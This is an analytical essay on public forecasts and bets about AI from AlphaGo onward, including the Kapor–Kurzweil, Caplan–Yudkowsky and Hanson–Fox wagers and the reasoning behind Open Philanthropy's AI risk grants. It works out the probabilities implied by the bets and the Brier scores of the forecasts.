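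The comment doesn't state what probability Yudkowsky or the superforecasters had given. A bet's implied probability is the one at which the bettor would break even, which depends on the terms, and the comment doesn't give them. If the stakes were equal, betting against AlphaGo made sense for anyone who put its chances below 50%. If the other side offered terms that matched the crowd's 65%, Yudkowsky would have risked $35 for every $65 he stood to win, and the bet would have been attractive even to someone who thought AlphaGo a slight favourite. "Betting with" the superforecasters suggests that they put AlphaGo's chances below 50%, but their forecast could have been 45% or 20%.

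If the 20% is a mistake, it is the opposite of the usual hindsight bias, because Yudkowsky remembered a lower probability than the crowd's for something that happened, and said he had shared that estimate. A vivid comment, a painful loss, or years of using AlphaGo as an example of surprise could distort memory in this direction. The last possibility matters for the wider dispute over AI because people on both sides have favourite examples.

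Yudkowsky had bet on Lee, but his writing from the week of the match would mislead anyone who read nothing else. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), which he wrote between the second and third games and annotated after the fourth, does not mention the bet. In it he argued that everything about AlphaGo fitted his side of the debate with Hanson, because one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else without trading parts with the firms that sold Go programs.

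One can believe that AI advances in sudden jumps without expecting a particular jump in March 2016, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he could not have predicted in 2015 that the jump would come in Go. But AlphaGo is weaker support for his theory because the theory gave him no advantage in forecasting the match, and he counted the result in its favour afterwards.

He did quote one dated prediction in the post. While the first game was still in doubt, he had tweeted that the most surprising result would be for either player to win "by three games instead of four or five" (which must mean a 3–2 score). A score that close would have been quite a coincidence, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and AlphaGo would have had to be almost exactly as good as Lee on that date. The actual 4–1 score is consistent with this, though he didn't predict a winner in the tweet. He was surprised that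 Lee won the fourth game, and wrote that the period in which a partly superhuman program can still lose to a person might be longer than he had thought.

### Two questions about Go

The Metaculus question of December 2015 closed on 1 March with a community prediction of 90%, well above the 64% for the match with Lee. The two figures are compatible because an AlphaGo win over Lee in March would also have counted as an AI beating a professional in 2016, so the December question had to be at least as likely to resolve yes. The extra 26 points or so covered the chance that AlphaGo would fail to beat Lee but some program would still beat a professional by the end of the year.

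The community forecast on the December question had also moved a great deal. One participant in the 2021 exchange said it jumped from about 20% to about 90% when people learned about Fan Hui, and Metaculus's scores fit that description. Its baseline score gives 0 to someone who says 50% throughout and 100 to someone who is certain of the right answer throughout. The community scored −4.4, as if it had said about 48% the whole time. By a rough calculation, a crowd that said 27% for the five weeks before the news and 90% for the five weeks after would have got the same score.

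The large surprise about Go came in January. One participant in the exchange wondered whether this was the 20% that Yudkowsky was remembering, and another thought the jump was what mattered for his argument, even if he had the timing wrong. Yudkowsky said in the same 2021 discussion that most of the shock had come from the win over Fan and relatively little from the win over Lee. His Facebook post of 27 January 2016 supports this.

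The question covered a single calendar year, so a forecast of 20% in December doesn't mean that people thought Go was a distant problem. Someone who was sure that a program would beat a professional within five years, and thought each year equally likely, would have answered 20%. Part of the surprise in January also came from DeepMind keeping its October result private for three months, rather than from the pace of AI research.

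The match with Lee was a narrower test, because by February forecasters already knew that a program could beat a professional. They were uncertain about how much stronger AlphaGo would get in the five months between the matches and how much better Lee was than Fan. The crowd had given AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, so its victory was not a great surprise to them.

Metaculus forecasters were more surprised when AlphaGo lost a game. After the second game, 73 of them answered *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, and the community prediction was 25%. Assuming the games were independent, that gave Lee only about a 9% chance in each. He won the fourth, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.56. Within a week, forecasters had gone from mildly confident in AlphaGo to somewhat overconfident.

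### The date of a forecast

The Good Judgment Open question page now shows a final crowd forecast of 98% for AlphaGo. The question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo had won two games and needed only one of the remaining three. The forecast and its score of 0.0004 are therefore very little evidence that forecasters were almost certain of the result before the match.

The site deals with this by averaging a forecaster's score over the days a question is open. Before the match, one user of Good Judgment Open remarked that changing a forecast on 9 March would hardly affect anyone's result. A crowd forecast of 65% until the first game and 98% afterwards would get an average score of about 0.11, almost the same as if it had never changed. The table compares the main forecasts. Every event in it happened, so higher forecasts score better.

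| Event | When | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI beats a professional in 2016 (Metaculus) | Before the Fan Hui news | About 20% | 0.64 |
| The same | 1 March 2016 | 90% | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee (one superforecaster) | Before the match | 5% | 0.90 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee (Metaculus) | Before the match | 64% | 0.13 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee (Good Judgment Open) | 8 March 2016 | 65% | 0.12 |
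| The same | 12 March 2016, after two games | 98% | 0.0004 |
| Lee wins at least one of the last three games (Metaculus) | After two games | 25% | 0.56 |

Selected rows of this table could support either the claim that forecasters failed to anticipate AlphaGo's success or the claim that they expected it. The forecasts relevant to the dispute over Yudkowsky's memory are those of the match itself from before 9 March. They contradict the claim that the crowd's figure was 20%, but they don't show what the superforecasters in the crowd thought.

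### Who was on the record

Christiano's side of the 2021 discussion raises the same problem. He thought AlphaGo was a much smaller leap than people claimed. Computer Go had improved by about one stone a year from 1980, a stone being roughly one amateur rank. By DeepMind's measurements, the version that beat Fan was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. At the earlier rate, programs would have gained four stones in those four years.

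Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen a measure in hindsight that made past progress look orderly. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. That is a fair defense of the graph, but someone still had to decide in 2014 or 2015 what it implied about Lee. Bostrom had started from nearly the same rate of progress and estimated that beating the best players would take a decade. Christiano conceded later in the conversation that he had understated how much of the gap lay between Fan's level and Lee's.

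Christiano also said that AlphaGo had been easy to see coming after an earlier paper on neural networks that play Go, and that people had discussed this extensively at the time. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on the record as having argued back then that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. He said the impressive feat would be to have actually predicted it. Christiano replied that the way to find out was to search his old LessWrong comments for mentions of Go.

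## Bets on machine intelligence from 2002 to January 2017

Leaving aside the wagers on AlphaGo, people who followed AI made four well-known public bets about it between 2002 and January 2017.

### Kapor and Kurzweil on the Turing test

Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) was the first wager on Long Bets, a public registry that the Long Now Foundation set up to encourage long-term thinking. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if no computer passes the Turing test by 2029, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if one does.

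Long Bets allows only even odds, so Kapor apparently thought a pass less likely than not and Kurzweil thought it more likely. The money they staked is little further evidence of their beliefs. Baer, Baker and colleagues explained in *Wanna Bet?* (2002), Wired magazine's feature on the launch, that the foundation invests the stakes and keeps half the growth to cover its costs. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, guessed that the stakes would grow by 3% a year at best, while shares might return 7%. At those rates, each dollar staked for 27 years brings the winner's charity about $4.40, while a dollar put into shares and donated at the end brings about $6.20. Even someone certain of winning would do more for their charity by buying shares and donating them later. Kapor and Kurzweil must have had other reasons to bet, such as publicity and the pleasure of being right.

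The rules are more useful than the stakes because they define "passing". Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A three-person committee fills in the details, with one member from each side and a third whom those two choose.

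That is far stricter than a chatbot fooling someone for five minutes. But a session has at least three trials, and the rules don't say how many the computer must pass, which is a large gap. If the judges could not tell the machine from a person at all, it would place in the top two by luck half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favor, so over three trials it would probably pass at least one and fail at least one. The rules also bar judges and human contestants whose intelligence has been "enhanced" by machines, for example by using an external computer, which would exclude nearly everyone with a phone if read literally.

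Kurzweil has not tried to win his bet on a technicality. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news for passing a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

The bet was still open in October 2025, when Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). That July, traders had given him 60% on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The Manifold market pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, so some of the difference may come from doubt about whether the official test will go smoothly. Interest in the test has faded. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge University AI centre, describes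 it as a formal benchmark that the field largely abandoned years ago.

If Kurzweil wins, he will deserve more credit for the date than for his reasoning. He expected programs that think like people to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, but language models came from training on text.

### Paying the pessimist first

Unlike Kapor and Kurzweil, a person who bets on the end of the world can't assume that anybody will be around to judge the result, and can't collect if they are right. In 2007 Yudkowsky suggested paying such a person in advance. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2020 would receive an ounce a year from a doubter until then, and would pay back two ounces a year for the next decade if gold still had value.

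Hanson objected that such bets would mostly reveal interest rates. A person may want money now because they expect the world to end or because they prefer having it sooner, and the price of the bet reflects both reasons. Yudkowsky added a note to the post accepting the objection.

The economist Garett Jones proposed a simpler version, a prepaid bet, in 2012. In the LessWrong discussion *Betting on bad futures*, Alice thinks the world will end within a year and Bob doesn't. Bob pays Alice today, and she can enjoy the money. If the world still exists a year later, she returns it with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

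Commenters pointed out that Alice, if sincere, would spend everything before the end, and that Bob would be foolish to lend to her. She could offer her house as security and keep living in it, but only if she owned one. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky reread Hanson's 2007 objection, called it "a bit knockdown", and wrote that he should have conceded at once.

### Ten dollars against a thousand

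Yudkowsky had already made a prepaid bet. In December 2008, a commenter called "Unknown" predicted under Yudkowsky's post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to Friendliness, his word for making an AI safe for humanity. Unknown added that the world would not end, and that "it will be interesting to hear Eliezer's excuses."

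Yudkowsky asked whether money would still be worth anything to Unknown in that situation. If so, he would take $10 up front and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. Unknown sent the $10 with a way to identify the sender later, and admitted that Yudkowsky's willingness to bet had moved Unknown very slightly towards his view.

Yudkowsky pays only if two things happen. Somebody has to build such an AI, and the world has to survive it. Call the chance of the first $s$, and the chance that the AI then ends the world $d$. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even when

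$$1000 \times s(1-d) = 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(1-d) = 1\%.$$

People with very different beliefs would break even on this bet. One might give superintelligence a 1% chance of ever arriving and think it would be harmless. Another might be sure it will arrive and 99% sure that it will kill everyone. A 10% chance of arrival with a 90% chance of disaster also gives a 1% chance that it arrives without disaster. A reader therefore can't tell from the bet alone whether someone expects no superintelligence or expects it to be fatal.

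Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson in 2008 that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. If he thought there was at least an even chance that someone would build a superintelligence carelessly, he needed to put the chance of disaster at 98% or more to expect a profit. But he hoped to help build a friendly one first, so his $s$ may have been lower. Interest also lowers the 98% threshold, because the break-even figure rises from 1% to 1.8% if $10 grows at 2% a year above inflation for 30 years.

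Unknown's beliefs are clearer, because a commenter called "entirelyuseless" claimed in January 2017 to be the person who had paid the $10 and explained them. The commenter wrote that they were certain that any future AI would be "nonaligned", meaning that its goals would not match human ones, and equally certain that the world would survive. Their main doubt was whether there would be any superintelligence at all.

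Another commenter had asked in 2008 what would count as an AI and how long the world would have to last. Unknown answered that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that a week would be enough, because Yudkowsky seemed to think an AI could take over in that time. Someone else wondered how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. That would now be hard to prove, because the companies behind the leading models of 2026 all employ people to work on safety. Yudkowsky could therefore refuse to pay even if one of their systems was clearly more intelligent than any human and life went on.

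### Ems or other AI

In August 2013 Hanson made his own bet with Joshua Fox, a LessWrong member, on which kind of human-level AI would dominate first. The bet does not depend on the end of the world or on interest rates. They will settle it when such machines first control more computing power than ordinary people do, counting human brains as computing power. If most of the machines' share then belongs to brain emulations or AI closely derived from them, Fox pays. Otherwise Hanson pays. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in an American stock index fund in 2013 has become, so neither gains from the date being near or far.

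To accept even odds, Hanson had to think that if any human-level AI came to dominate, it would more likely than not be ems, and Fox had to think the opposite. Hanson's reason was much the same as in 2008, that copying the detail in a human mind should take far less work than inventing a substitute. Neither had to believe that human-level AI would arrive soon, or at all, or have any view on whether it would be dangerous.

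A few days later they added a test for doubtful cases. A judge would ask whether the winning machines were closer to an emulation of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language models are clearly closer to the algorithms. Hanson later made a similar bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett, and in October 2024 Metaculus users gave Hanson a 3% chance in Barnett's question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The forecast came from 71 people and was about a different bet, but it suggests that Hanson would now have trouble finding anyone to bet on ems at even odds.

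Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, explained why such bets are rare. After human extinction there is nobody to pay. In a utopia money may be worthless, and by then the bettors might have merged with other minds or exist in thousands of copies. A bettor may also die before the bet is settled. Fox suggested betting on earlier signs, such as a debate in Congress about the "intelligence explosion" or the first doctoral thesis on friendly AI. One could also bet now on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and might know better. Fox thought retirement savings were a poor guide to what people believe about the future, because most people who don't save are just bad at planning ahead.

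LessWrong kept a registry of its members' bets, with six entries. Only two are directly about AI, Unknown's bet and the one between Hanson and Fox. The others include bets on the Higgs boson, terrorism in 2010 and whether Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel would win a Hugo award. Yudkowsky is a party to four of the six. The registry is incomplete and omits even his bet with Caplan, so it doesn't show how many bets people made. Still, it is striking that so few of the listed bets were about AI, the forum's favorite subject, when its members often praised betting as a test of belief.

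One of the remaining entries is indirectly about AI. In 2012 a member called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100 and gets back $200 in real terms in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form and people still work, grow old and die. Yudkowsky keeps the money if AI has either destroyed the world or made it wonderful. The bet also provides almost no information because it runs for a century. At a real interest rate of just 0.7% a year, $100 doubles in 100 years, so Yudkowsky could be certain of losing and still break even.

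### Caplan and Yudkowsky on the end of the world

The most cited bet began on 17 January 2017, when Caplan announced it on the economics blog EconLog. Caplan had paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which are unusually careful. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", whatever else has happened. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. The two men agreed to ignore the possibility that everyone is living in a simulation. Other clauses cover heirs and an unreliable inflation index.

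These terms cover only part of the wider argument about AI danger. One commenter pointed out that a nuclear war started by an AI would not count as the end of the world unless it killed everyone. Caplan could therefore collect $200 after a disaster that pessimists would regard as proof of their case.

To find the implied probability, suppose Yudkowsky invests the $100 at a real interest rate $r$. After 13 years he has $100(1+r)^{13}$. If $p$ is the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, he expects to repay $200(1-p)$. He breaks even when the two are equal:

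$$100(1+r)^{13} = 200(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

With no interest, $p$ is 50%. At an interest rate of 2% a year above inflation it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, because the $100 doubles from interest alone. If Yudkowsky cared only about the money, he should have taken the bet if he thought the chance of doom was above $p$. Caplan should have taken it if he thought the chance was below $p$.

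So at 2%, the bet is consistent with Caplan giving doom a 30% chance, and doesn't by itself show that he was optimistic. His words are much better evidence. He called the worry "fanciful" and said that, in his mind, this was "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought it made sense if the purpose was for two prominent intellectuals to go on record. Another reader, Ted Sanders, broke it into three bets: that both men or their estates would remember and bother to settle, that interest rates would stay low, and that the world would survive. Sanders thought the first affected the bet's value most.

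If Caplan saw a risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, taking the bet implies that he was more confident the world would survive than if he had been sure of being paid. Suppose he thought there was an 80% chance that Yudkowsky would pay up if the world survived. Then, at 2% interest, he would break even at a 19% chance of doom rather than 35%.

Yudkowsky explained his side of the bet in the comment where he also mentioned losing his bet on AlphaGo. He had noticed that Caplan kept winning bets, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving, to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability". He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that people might infer something from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask."

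The joke makes the calculation unreliable, because the formula assumes a bettor who wants to win and Yudkowsky wanted to lose. One reader, Kevin Dick, guessed that Yudkowsky saw a minuscule chance that Caplan's betting skill could affect the outcome, which would make the bet very cheap insurance. Another commenter replied to Caplan that nobody could work out what Yudkowsky believed if he had a preference like that.

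### The bet as a forecast for 2030

In a 2021 discussion, Cotra asked Yudkowsky where he would disagree with the superforecasters, and her question assumed that he gave doom by 2030 a chance of more than two-thirds. Yudkowsky had never said so. Cotra later confirmed that she had inferred it from his bet with Caplan and had misread the odds. Yudkowsky receives $100 up front and repays $200 if he is wrong, so he gains $100 if he is right and loses $100 if he is wrong. Those are even odds, not the two to one that the figures $100 and $200 might suggest, and they imply a probability of 50% before interest and less after it.

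Yudkowsky complained that people's mistakes about him tended to make his views look more extreme than they were. This one survived several careful readers.

In the LessWrong thread *At what point will we know if Eliezer's predictions are right or wrong*, a commenter described the bet as Yudkowsky's "specific claim" that the world would end by January 2030. Someone replied that even if the bet reflected a real probability a little above 50% of that happening, survival past 2030 would only rule out the worst half of the futures Yudkowsky had considered and would not prove him wrong.

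That reply is right, but the bet is poor evidence that he gave even a 50% chance. He said at the time that it might not reflect a considered view, and in 2012 he had accepted that prepaid bets mostly measure interest rates. A better record of what he expected is from 2016, when he wrote that nobody, himself included, had good knowledge of when advanced AI would arrive. If forced to infer a forecast from his own behavior, he wrote, he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years, or roughly 2024 to 2056. He added that the range partly reflected what he could usefully plan for. Spreading the probability evenly across that range, which he did not do, would put about a fifth of it before 2030, and that is the probability of AI arriving, not of the world ending.

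In January 2017, Yudkowsky seems to have taken the possibility of doom before 2030 seriously and to have thought he couldn't assume the world would last much longer. His view was much more pessimistic than Caplan's, but it wasn't a forecast.

It also limits how much evidence reaching 2030 safely would provide. If a pessimist really had given doom by 2030 a 50% chance, a safe outcome would be twice as likely on Caplan's view as on theirs, which is modest evidence against them. If they had given it a 10% chance, a safe outcome would be only about 1.1 times as likely on Caplan's view.

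### Do such bets reveal beliefs?

The best argument for these bets is that bettors have to agree on details they would otherwise leave vague. In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky settled in one sentence whether "the end of the world" included a war that killed half of humanity, which readers could otherwise have argued about for years. Reputation also matters, perhaps more than the money, and Caplan valued his unbeaten record much more than $100.

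A betting record is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because bettors choose their opponents. Sanders suggested that Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Another reader commented drily on people who try to show they are sincere about the most serious matters by betting sums that are tiny relative to their incomes.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* (2024) describes a later bet with the same design and higher stakes. Vasco Grilo, a donor to charities, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Colbourn, who supported PauseAI, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any heir was alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Colbourn thought he had a roughly even chance of never having to pay.

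Colbourn said openly that he bet mainly to show how seriously he took the danger. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Several commenters told him that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply, but he answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income. One critic disliked the practice of betting for publicity, because such a bet looks like a statement of belief and may not be one.

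In 2026 Caplan found a second person to accept the terms he had agreed with Yudkowsky. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) gives his name as Greg Colburn, almost certainly the same man with his name spelled differently. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The table shows the chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even in each bet.

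| Bet | Length | No real interest | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colburn, 2026 | Under 4 years | 50% | About 46% | About 40% |

The shorter bets are much more informative, despite having the same basic terms. Money that doubles in less than four years earns over 18% a year, and few people would pay that much for a loan without an unusual reason. Caplan called the new bet a much better deal for himself. But AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so he thought a pessimist should have found Caplan's defeat easier to foresee than before.

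Critics say the design has a problem even with a shorter deadline. If the pessimist spends the money, the doubter has little reason to expect repayment, but if the pessimist sets aside enough to repay, they lock up twice what they received and gain nothing by betting. Yudkowsky made much the same argument in the discussion of Grilo's bet. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, but said he had been advised that a contract secured by his house would probably not be enforceable.

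One recent critic suggested betting on policy instead. Someone who expects disaster without a moratorium on new data centres could bet that governments will impose one, and would then win in the futures where they are most likely to be alive to spend the money. Someone replied that it is hard to know in which futures money matters most, since a campaigner may have little left to spend it on if excellent laws pass and the danger is over, and it may be too late for money to help if no such laws come close to passing.

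More broadly, Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This might be a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, but it is much weaker against someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of it over 13 years. For that person, the chance of never having to repay a loan is worth only about 0.8 percentage points of extra interest a year, far less than the gap between mortgage and credit card rates.

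## 2015 to 2019: the reasons funders gave for AI risk grants

Bettors staked thousands of dollars on the future of AI, while charitable funders spent millions, and some of those funders published their reasons. The fullest record comes from Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Readers can check whether a grant fits the reasons the funder gave for it, whereas a blog commenter's view may not affect anything else the commenter does.

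A grant has no implied probability of the kind a bet has, though. If a grant costs $C$ and success would be worth $V$, the grant makes sense when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{V}.$$

Open Philanthropy's write-ups put no dollar value on preventing an AI catastrophe. A $30 million grant makes sense at a 10% chance of doing $300 million worth of good, or at a 1% chance of doing $3 billion worth. We therefore can't tell what a funder expected from the amount alone, and the written reasons matter more.

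### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, began as a critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky, and published a long case against it in 2012. He saw no good reason to expect people to build what he called agents, AI systems that act on goals of their own, when they could build tools instead. Few AI experts had endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he took this as a sign that the experts knew of strong objections.

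Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, and it had seemed to him to make much the same case that MIRI had been making without success. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem. The book's critics didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none that he saw used his distinction between tools and agents.

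He reconstructed this later, but his account is fairly trustworthy. Hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting the book to do well, and he remembered the opposite. His criticism, reliably dated to 2012, also fits the account.

Two GiveWell pages from August 2015 show the funder's view partway through this change. In one, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), staff thought it plausible that machines would match people at many or all cognitive tasks this century. They were highly uncertain about when this would happen and how fast AI would go from below human ability to above it. They pointed out that chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

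The other page, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), explains a grant of $1,186,000. Elon Musk had given the institute, a nonprofit run by volunteers, $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and GiveWell's money helped raise the number of funded projects to 37. Staff thought it "premature" to be confident about which research would matter. They also noticed that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, and suspected that small budgets and long proposals had put off some leading groups.

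The gap GiveWell noticed two months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui was important, because all the leading AI systems of 2026 depend on deep learning. But GiveWell mentioned deep learning only as one example of a cutting-edge topic and did not predict that it would become the dominant method.

### At least 10% within 20 years

Open Philanthropy's main public forecast about AI dates from 6 May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

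That leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then caused such a change. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could cause the change directly.

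Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by May 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

Surveys gave him some support. Researchers asked the most-cited living AI scientists for the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he thought most of them had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who were early-career AI researchers. Together with three other researchers, they listed the "core open problems" of AI, meaning important kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

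The list of problems was not obviously long, and several might have overlapping solutions or be solved by better deep learning. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The group's own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2008 about whether AI needed a few large insights or many small ones. Karnofsky considered the question very much open, but thought recent progress had provided more evidence for a few broad insights.

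Karnofsky's account of the technology has proved accurate, since researchers have extended deep learning to an enormous range of tasks. His forecast remains open until 2036 and will be hard to score even then, because "at least 10%" covers both 10% and 60%, which would receive very different scores. If transformative AI arrives in time, their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they would be 0.01 and 0.36.

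He tried to show that the figure wasn't just a default for anything uncertain by giving chances of 5% or less, over the same 20 years, to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat and to a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer. The comparison helps a little, but he also wrote that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he didn't expect to convince outsiders. Readers can therefore know what he concluded in 2016 but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

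The post also covers only how quickly AI might advance. Karnofsky left the risks of AI for later posts, so the 10% is not a probability of catastrophe.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, wrote a companion study of AI timelines and updated it until July 2016. Muehlhauser's stricter standard was a machine that could do 95% of the occupations on a US government list as well as the typical person paid to do them. He was 70% sure that such a machine was between 10 and 120 years away, and wrote that he could "confidently predict" it would not arrive within 10 years.

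That deadline had passed by July 2026, and he was right. AI could do a lot of office work by then, but it couldn't do the jobs of nurses or plumbers. If the remaining 30% was split evenly between earlier and later dates, "confidently" meant about 85%, and his Brier score would be an excellent 0.02 or so.

Muehlhauser also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about part of their reasoning, such as the lessons of past failed predictions, their overall forecast rarely changed. He suspected the same might be true of his own. If so, the reasons people published for their dates influenced those dates less than they seemed to.

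### Funding MIRI despite doubts

Later in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after an unusually thorough review. MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, used mathematics and logic to study how a reliable reasoner should work. One question was how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. Four advisers, seven professors and a graduate student reviewed recent papers, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

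With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. The funder compared all of it to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Christiano, one of the advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about it, which is useful context for his later arguments with Yudkowsky.

The advisers strongly agreed that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That condition looks much more likely to be met now than it did in 2016. The advisers didn't say what would count as useful, so whether they were right about the research is still a matter of judgment.

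Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. MIRI was right, but someone who thought the research was poor would have predicted the same thing, so the result doesn't help settle who was right about its quality.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016 partly because it thought it might have misjudged MIRI's work. It also credited MIRI with explaining early and in detail why an AI's goals might not match human values. It wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard methods could fail, and thought MIRI was suited to this because MIRI gave "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents". So Open Philanthropy was less pessimistic than MIRI at the time, although it gave no number for either view.

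A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that the funder had decided against in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its larger grant to MIRI. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one MIRI result, on "logical induction". The funder had also made several other AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. It offered no new view of when AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, so the larger amount doesn't by itself show that it had become much more worried about AI.

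In its 2016 write-up, Open Philanthropy saw a "strong chance" that it would renew the grant the next year, and it did. It also thought it was unlikely to keep renewing after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It then gave about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Those grants are consistent with the earlier statement, because Open Philanthropy may have decided that the case had become strong enough.

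### Berkeley and OpenAI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy also gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. This grant's write-up includes an explicit probability because the funder had begun recording the predictions behind its decisions to check later. Staff saw a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's advisers. They must therefore have thought each outcome at least 50% likely.

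Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the result. It would provide almost no evidence of the forecasters' skill anyway, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whatever happens.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the largest and most disputed grant, $30 million over three years for OpenAI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit. Karnofsky joined its board and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

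Open Philanthropy argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". It thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important in that case, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It named OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined leading research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI.

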